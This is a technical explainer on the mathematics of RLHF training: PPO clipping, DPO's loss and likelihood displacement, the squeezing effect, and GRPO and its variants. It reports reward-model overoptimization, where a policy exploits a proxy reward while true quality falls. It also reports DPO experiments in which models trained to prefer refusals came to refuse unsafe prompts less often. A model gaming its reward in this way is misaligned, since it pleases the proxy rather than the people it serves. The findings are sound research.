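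Sampling answers is expensive, so implementations commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when it was sampled:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Maximizing the average of ρₜ Aₜ without a limit could change the policy drastically on the strength of a few samples. PPO therefore maximizes the average of

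min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, give 0.1 or 0.2 as typical values of ε, and InstructGPT used 0.2. Inside the band, the two terms are equal and PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step. Outside it, there are four cases, shown here for ε = 0.2:

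| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Effect on the sampled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2, flat | No further push: it has already become more likely |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7, sloped | Push upwards continues |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8, flat | No further push: it has already become less likely |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3, sloped | Push downwards continues |

Because all tokens share the model's weights, updates for other tokens can lower the probability of a token with a positive advantage, for example to a ratio of 0.7. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient in that case, so clipping never blocks an update that would move the ratio back toward 1.

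Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further outside the band, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation to a trust region, a strict limit on how far one update may move the policy. In the example above, one step took the rare token from 0.10 to 0.19, a ratio of 1.89. The ratio is exactly 1 before the first step, so clipping could not have prevented the jump. Afterwards, it would only have stopped the token from contributing to further increases. If training takes a single step per batch, clipping never takes effect. According to the publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter on reinforcement learning, the KL penalty then does most of the regularizing.

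When PPO takes several steps per batch, some limit on how far the policy moves can matter a great deal. In the original PPO experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, largely because training on one task left the policy much worse than the random one.

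Even when clipping works as intended, it limits the change in each iteration, not the total change. Each iteration starts by setting π_old to the current policy, which moves the band. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 and gains 20% per iteration reaches 0.95 after 25 iterations without leaving the band, and InstructGPT was trained for 500 iterations. Only the KL penalty compares the policy with the model from which training began. The band's width is also proportional to the token's probability, so in one iteration a token at 0.70 can rise by 0.14 but a token at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. This difference affects how fast entropy falls.

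### Reward-model overoptimization

InstructGPT was trained using PPO with a learned reward, and labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But too much optimization against a reward model can do harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this starts to happen.

Collecting human labels throughout training would have been too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT took the labelers' place as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies, either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the policy moved away from its starting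 point, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL(policy ‖ initial policy), these curves fitted the gold score:

PPO: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. For PPO, the derivative is zero at the peak, where d = exp(a/b − 1). On the fitted curve, the whole gain disappears when d is e times as large, or at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. For best-of-n, it disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

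Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policy size made little difference to where the peak occurred. Random error in the proxy can explain why the gold score grows more slowly than the proxy score, but under simple assumptions about that error, it can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

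Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, and in those runs KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding a penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. Its effect on the gold score was similar to stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings. The result is also about reward, so it doesn't show how the penalty affects diversity.

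The same kind of curve turned up for DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). More recent work has asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a choice among answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

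σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, allowing the policy to move further can't raise this ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the data show that growth is slow but do not settle its exact form. They sampled 8,192 answers to each test prompt, then either applied best-of-n or reweighted the samples by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the tilted distribution directly. Both methods gave nearly the same growth with M. This suggests that the limit comes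 from the preference data rather than from PPO's updates, but neither method trains a policy, so this remains to be tested with PPO itself.

Using a program to check answers removes the need for a learned reward model, though the program can have loopholes too. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that many developers of reasoning models turn them off.

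### Why many teams dropped the value network

In 2025, Srivastava and Aggarwal still called PPO the de facto standard for RLHF. A year later, Jiang and colleagues described a shift in recent work towards methods without a value network, such as GRPO.

PPO with a learned reward takes a lot of compute and memory because it needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The value network is itself a large language model and must be trained alongside the policy. It is also hard to train well, and Lambert writes that researchers haven't established best practices for it. When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right and there is no KL penalty, the value network has to predict at each token how likely the policy is to end up right. Halfway through a proof, that can be nearly as hard as finishing the proof.

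GRPO replaces PPO's learned value model with a baseline that is easy to compute for language models but usually not for robots: the average score of several answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a similar method, compares each answer with the average of the others. The drawback is that every token in an answer then gets the same advantage from the score, including the tokens of a mistake that the model later corrected.

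Some developers still use a value network. Tülu 3 used one initialized from a reward model, as in InstructGPT, for its training on verifiable rewards. Manning lists VAPO, a value-based variant, among recent refinements for reasoning. A value network's estimates for individual steps could become more useful as developers train agents that search the web or run code, because one bad action can spoil a long task. Most teams that gave up the value network kept much of the rest of PPO. For example, GRPO, the best-known replacement, uses the same clipped ratio.

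## How does DPO change the probabilities?

DPO minimizes a loss on a fixed set of answer pairs instead of repeatedly sampling and scoring answers as PPO does, so it needs only two models, the policy and the reference model. This works because the formula for the tilted distribution can be rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy is optimal.

### Deriving the loss

Solved for the reward, the formula for the tilted distribution p is

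r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one,

P(w ≻ l | x) = σ( β log [p(w | x) / ref(w | x)] − β log [p(l | x) / ref(l | x)] )

DPO puts the policy π in place of p and adjusts its weights to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is therefore

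loss = −log σ( β log [π(w | x) / ref(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / ref(l | x)] )

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β log [π/ref], which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that the substitution loses nothing in principle, because for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, and that constant has no effect.

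DPO has the same target as RLHF, so it also causes preference collapse. At β = 0.1, fitting a 70% majority for w multiplies π(w)/π(l) by about 4,800. But many datasets record only one choice per pair. If the network can fit each pair separately, the loss on such data keeps falling as this ratio grows and never reaches a minimum, so β affects how fast the ratio grows but does not limit it.

### The gradient

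With r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss is

∇ loss = −β σ( r̂(l) − r̂(w) ) [ ∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l) ]

Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down with equal force. The factor σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) sets the strength of both pushes. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model and both implicit rewards are zero. It rises to 0.88 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is 2 points higher, and falls to 0.12 if it is 2 points lower. Pairs whose preferred answer already has a much higher implicit reward therefore contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor can cause the model to degenerate.

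DPO trains on answers from a dataset rather than on what the policy currently generates, so it lowers the probability of every rejected answer, however improbable it already is. PPO rarely lowers the probability of an answer that the policy almost never produces, because it rarely samples that answer.

### How both answers can become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. At β = 0.1, these policies compare as follows:

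| Policy | log π(w) | log π(l) | Gap in implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both answers fall | −24 | −40 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| One rises, one falls | −13 | −29 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| Both answers rise | −2 | −18 | 1.4 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the preferred answer has become 55 times less likely and the rejected one 66 million times less likely. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22, the same drop as if the preferred answer had become very likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred answer's probability.

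*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes an argument that the average log probability of preferred answers must fall. If SFT has fitted the reference model to the preferred answers, they are distributed like samples from that model. Averaged over such samples, log [π(y)/ref(y)] equals −KL(ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever π differs from the reference model.

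The argument depends on that match. If both answers in each pair are samples from the reference model, only the average log probability over preferred and rejected answers together has to fall. For example, if the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives the preferred answer 0.9 and the rejected one 0.1, the preferred answer's log probability rises by 0.59 and the rejected one's falls by 1.61, so the average falls by 0.51.

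### Where the probability goes when the answers are similar

When both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it, and the DPO loss doesn't determine which ones. Razin and colleagues studied this in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. After a short round of SFT, they trained three small open models with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten prompts.

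Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average and raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of tokens including "Maybe", "No" and "Never". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this displacement was harmless because the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

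This happens because of how the network computes logits. It turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points the same way, including tokens that appear nowhere in the data.

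Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the first of which represents negation: (1, 1) for "No", (1.5, −0.5) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1.5). The subtraction cancels the negation the two tokens share, and the first coordinate becomes negative because "Never" has the larger value. One unit of movement in that direction changes the logits by +1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". If the three probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, three units of movement lower "No" to 0.30 and raise "Yes" to 0.70. The loss falls throughout this movement because the probability of "No" keeps rising relative to that of "Never".

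For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the hidden embeddings, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If H(y) is the sum of the hidden embeddings along an answer,

CHES = H(w) · H(l) − H(w) · H(w)

To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The preferred answers lost more log probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained log probability in those with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the losses, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign.

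DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts even when it is trained to prefer refusals. The researchers had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer unsafe prompts twice, marked refusals as preferred, and trained each model with DPO on its own pairs. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on new prompts. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss to directly reward a high probability for the preferred answer also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

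Such failures are probably not typical, since a dataset in which both responses to each prompt are refusals is close to the worst case. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved models' general ability to follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless in that setting.

### The squeezing effect

Dissimilar answers can cause a different problem, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, they show that lowering the probability of an already unlikely token moves probability to the most likely token and away from nearly all the others.

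It follows from the same softmax arithmetic as PPO's update for a single token. A downward push of size η raises every other token's logit by η p(i), so the most likely token's logit rises most. Take four tokens and a push of size 1, applied either to the least likely token or to the most likely one:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
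| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.08. Most of that gain comes from B and C, even though nobody had marked them as bad. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of every other token.

People or other models often wrote the answers in a fixed dataset, so many rejected answers are improbable under the policy, like D. However, DPO also pushes up the preferred answer, which makes the effect harder to predict, and Ren and Sutherland prove the effect only for logistic regression, a simpler model. They therefore tested for it by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences.

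During DPO, all of these became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred answer, given the answer's earlier tokens. Over eight epochs, the total log probability of these most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63, a faster rise than SFT had produced for the preferred answers themselves (from −130 to −90). The policy now gave much more probability to whatever was already most likely, whether or not labelers would like it. The researchers suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. They also confirmed that longer SFT before DPO makes the preferred answers' probability fall more, as expected from the KL argument.

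Their remedy is to include the rejected answers in SFT. This makes those answers more likely before DPO pushes them down, so the push causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model given ordinary SFT, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces squeezing to the downward push on rejected answers, but proposes changing the optimizer. In models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing to rejected answers that are already easy to reject, because the gradient's weighting often doesn't shrink the push on them enough.

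### When DPO has the same optimum as RLHF

DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy if labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data include enough comparisons among all the answers to reveal the labelers' true preferences, the network can represent the tilted distribution, and training reaches the minimum. Real training falls short of several of these conditions.

The dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible answers, and DPO can raise the probability of answers outside it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The dataset contains one comparison, which prefers the first answer to the second. Any policy that sometimes produces the first answer and never produces the second minimizes the DPO loss, even if it gives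 the first a probability of 0.1 and the third a probability of 0.9.

In RLHF, a reward model trained on the same comparison might also overrate the third answer. But PPO's KL penalty applies to every answer the policy generates, even those outside the dataset. Real reference models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a small probability usually makes the penalty large enough to keep the policy from favoring that answer. If the reference model gave the third answer a probability of one in a million, a policy that produced it 90% of the time would lose about 1.2 points of reward to the penalty at β = 0.1.

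Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find by fully optimizing a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot be found this way. The theorem does not show that DPO training will produce those other policies. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, however, DPO did raise the probability of answers absent from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers improbable.

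If a policy can't represent the optimum, more data won't fix that. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a case with three answers whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model makes them equally likely, but the policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can raise the probability of the first answer only by lowering that of the second, which is the best. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO sets θ to fit their reward difference of 1. At β = 1 this gives θ ≈ 1 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best answer's probability has dropped from 1/3 to 0.09, and the average reward from 2.00 to 1.85.

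Every label in this example is correct, and the data may be unlimited. As long as the other pairs appear at all, a flexible enough reward model would learn all three rewards, and RLHF would move θ in the opposite direction. DPO's result depends on which pairs appear most often in the dataset.

RLHF doesn't always come out ahead, though. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimization, judged by true reward minus the KL penalty:

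| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

Shi and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. The results matched the table, although they used a version of DPO that sampled new answers during training.

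A separate reward model has a further advantage when data is limited. A reward may depend on only a few features of an answer, while a policy has to encode at every token how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features matter. They show that with n comparisons, a reward model's error is about k log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least about d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these expressions come to 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. In their tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward by a wider margin when there were fewer comparisons.

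Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires the optimal RLHF policy to give every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This seems too strict, because the derivation holds whichever answer is more likely under the optimal policy. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer answer w to answer l, β is 0.1, and the reference model's log probability is 10 higher for l than for w. The optimal policy reduces that gap by about 8.5, so l is still about 4.6 times as likely as w, and both DPO and RLHF have this policy as their target. Their analysis does show that a policy can fit the preferences well and still produce the rejected answer more often than the preferred one.

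### What the variants change

Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the gap in log ratios a finite target of 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. Its loss is the squared difference between the gap and this target. In the example where both answers fell, the gap had reached 14, so IPO would reduce it. But the loss depends only on the gap, so it can be zero even when both answers become less likely, for example if the log-probability of the preferred answer falls from −20 to −24 and that of the rejected one from −22 to −31. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well as with DPO.

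Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs, because each answer is labeled good or bad on its own. The loss compares each answer's implicit reward with a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. When a good answer loses probability, its part of the loss increases, which discourages displacement. With a baseline of zero and equal weights, the fall in the preferred answer's log-probability from −20 to −24 raises its part of the loss from 0.50 to 0.60. But the rejected answer's part falls from 0.50 to 0.14, so the total loss still decreases and displacement remains possible.

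Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and compares the two answers' average log probability per token, with a required margin between them. If the preferred answer has 10 tokens and the rejected one 20, log probabilities of −24 and −40 become averages of −2.4 and −2.0. The rejected answer has the higher average, so SimPO keeps training the model to favor the preferred one, although the pair would already count as well separated under DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO and attributes this to the length adjustment, the margin and the independence from a poorly calibrated reference model. However, nothing in SimPO's loss ties the policy to its starting point.

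On-policy DPO uses the same loss as DPO but keeps training on new pairs, which the current policy generates and a labeler or reward model ranks. In the three-answer example, if the policy produced the third answer 90% of the time, that answer would soon be compared with the others, and training would lower its probability if it was bad. The rejected answers are also likely under the policy, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing. Shi and colleagues prove that, if the pairs are chosen in a suitable way, the gradient approximates that of reward minus the KL penalty. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow, and in their experiments RLHF did better than on-policy DPO when rewards were large.

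Sampling from the policy removes only some of the problems. The models in the refusal experiment generated their own training pairs, and their refusal rates still collapsed because the paired answers were too similar. New samples also can't expand what a policy is able to represent. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable and sharply reduce performance.

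### DPO and PPO in experiments

In the first comparisons, Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and matched or beat it at summarization and single-turn dialogue. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of DPO's advantage to a weak reward model, which was based on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs. By their analysis, DPO should outperform PPO when the reward model is weak in this way.

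Xu and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. After they tuned PPO carefully, it beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to competitive programming. Large batches, normalized advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the policy improved PPO most. They also found that DPO did worse when the dataset's answers differed from what the model would write, and improved when they reduced the mismatch.

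*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, from the same year, found a gain of 8% from better preference data but only 2.5% from replacing DPO with PPO, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also says that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much as training with DPO, and recommends PPO mainly when the preference data are limited or the policy has to find answers beyond them.

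Later results don't produce one ranking either. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, with several objectives, including DPO and a direct reward. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original instruction-tuned model from its family, leaving out ties:

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
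|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO from the original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

After SFT, DPO has a higher win rate than the direct reward for Qwen but a lower one for Gemma. The trained models were not compared directly with each other, so these figures rank them only indirectly. For Qwen, the starting point mattered more than the choice of objective. DPO without SFT lost slightly more often than it won, and SFT alone accounted for most of the 82.0% win rate. This fits the view that DPO works best when the reference model already produces answers like those in the dataset.

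Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, also found that DPO gave better quality and consistency than GRPO when they adapted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to statistics. Their data suited DPO because Google's Gemini had generated answer pairs with clear differences in quality. The result covers only one small model in one field.

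## How does GRPO change the probabilities, and what do its variants alter?

GRPO returns to PPO's approach of learning from newly sampled answers, with a group average in place of the value network.

### From a group of answers to an update

In *DeepSeekMath*, the policy generates a group of G answers to each prompt in a batch, and a reward model scores each one. In RLVR, a program does the scoring. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

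Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token of the answer gets this same advantage. Training then maximizes

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KLᵢₜ ]

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, ρᵢₜ is PPO's clipped ratio, and KLᵢₜ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token. DeepSeekMath's algorithm also replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round of training. Its KL penalty therefore limits drift within a round, but not the total drift from the original model.

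When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on how many answers are right. For groups of eight they are:

| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Total upward push | Total without dividing by std |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

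When only one of eight answers to a hard question is right, GRPO strongly raises the probability of that answer and slightly lowers the probability of each wrong one. On a nearly solved question with one wrong answer, it mostly lowers the probability of the mistake. Groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong provide no training signal. If the policy solves a question 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight contain no right answer and are therefore uninformative. With 128 answers per group, the figure falls to 28%.

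As in PPO, a common right answer gains more probability than a rare one with the same advantage, because the policy samples it more often. This stops once every sampled answer to a question is right. After that, only updates on other questions change how probability is divided among the right answers.

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so upward and downward pushes balance. If eight equally long answers share the same opening sentence, the pushes on that sentence cancel in the first gradient step. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds for any part of the gradient that all the answers have in common, so only the differences between answers contribute to learning. As the group size rose from 2 to 256 in the paper's experiments, the measured net strength of the combined update levelled off instead of growing in proportion. Sampling more answers takes more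 computation but helps only if the extra answers push the policy in new directions.

### The difficulty bias

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the relative weight of questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is smallest for those questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. In the table, a group with one right answer gets 66% as much upward push as a group with four. Without the division, it would get 44%.

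Groups split evenly between right and wrong answers get the largest total push, though dividing by the standard deviation narrows their lead over less even groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true of the one unusual answer to a very easy or very hard prompt, but not of the group as a whole.

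If p is the chance of a right answer, the average policy gradient for large groups is the gradient of p when rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation. With the division, it is the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so training maximizes that instead. Raising the success rate on one question from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Both p and 2 arcsin √p are highest when p is 1, so a policy that solved every question would maximize both. The difference matters when changing the weights to improve the success rate on one question lowers it on another.

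### The length bias

The factor 1/|yᵢ| in the objective also creates a bias. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. The push on each token is −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so a policy that keeps answering wrongly learns to write longer wrong answers. Among right answers, the bias favors shorter ones, because their tokens get a stronger upward push.

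DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model trained without SFT, wrote longer answers as training went on. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for part of this growth, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also found self-correction phrases, such as "wait", in the base model's answers before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used these phrases more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

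Their fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. In their experiments, wrong answers stopped getting longer and reasoning performance did not decline. They also found that several popular open-source implementations of PPO were dividing by answer length before GRPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include this division.

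Other measurements suggest that the size of the bias varies. *R²PO* (2026) compared answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems before and after early GRPO training. Right answers stayed at about 212 tokens on average, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. Part of this growth may be because the problems the model still got wrong after training are likely to be harder. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in GRPO as fairly small because pushes on right and wrong answers roughly balance. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that dividing by length made training unstable for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but not for a similar-sized model distilled from a reasoning model. The base model's answers to a single prompt varied much more in length, so dividing by length gave them more unequal weights.

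A common alternative to Dr. GRPO's remedy is to add up the pushes on all tokens in the group and divide by the total number of tokens. Every token in a group then has the same weight, but that weight is smaller in groups with longer answers. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries for language models, including TRL, verl and slime, have adopted this version.

Some developers keep both of GRPO's divisions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, argues that dividing by length keeps a long episode of tool use from outweighing a short one in the update. Removing this division gives an unbiased gradient of the average reward but gives the longest answers the most influence.

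### DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

Three further variants change the clipping of the ratio ρ. DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) raises only the upper edge of the clipping band, so unlikely tokens can gain more probability in one iteration (see the section on entropy for the consequences). GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. If this ratio leaves the band, clipping applies to every token of the answer. CISPO (clipped importance-sampling policy optimization) caps the ratio and uses the capped value as a fixed weight on the gradient of the token's log probability, so every token stays in the update.

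Take an answer of four tokens with an advantage of +1, and suppose that earlier steps on the same batch have moved the first token's ratio to 1.25 and left the others at 1. The methods then give these weights to each token's gradient, ignoring the division by length:

| Method | First token | Each other token |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, band from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| DAPO, band from 0.8 to 1.28 | 1.25 | 1 |
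| GSPO, band from 0.95 to 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| CISPO, ratio capped at 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

The GSPO row is zero because the geometric mean of the four ratios is 1.06. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that GSPO clips a much larger share of tokens than GRPO, and that this increases the length bias.

As described in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), DAPO also averages over all tokens in a group and uses only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The other groups provide no reward signal because their advantages are all zero, so discarding them lets developers fill the batch with groups that do provide one.

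Developers mix these parts freely. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a JetBrains coding model trained with DAPO's asymmetric band and token averaging, but without dividing advantages by the standard deviation. *HybridResearcher* (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research agent whose training is based on CISPO. K2-Horizon's loss also uses a ratio capped at 2 as a fixed weight. In a paper, "GRPO" may therefore refer to any of several different updates.

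### A KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly in the loss, and this difference changes the gradient.

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible answers, so training estimates it from sampled tokens. With u as the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, the two common estimators are

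K1 = −log u

K3 = u − 1 − log u

The estimators K1 and K3 both average to KL(policy ‖ reference) over the policy's own samples. DeepSeekMath uses K3, which usually varies less than K1 and, unlike K1, can't be negative for a single token.

An estimator can be correct on average and still have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the chance of drawing each sample and the estimate for that sample, so the true gradient has a term for each effect. Putting the penalty in the reward includes only the first term, and putting it in the loss includes only the second.

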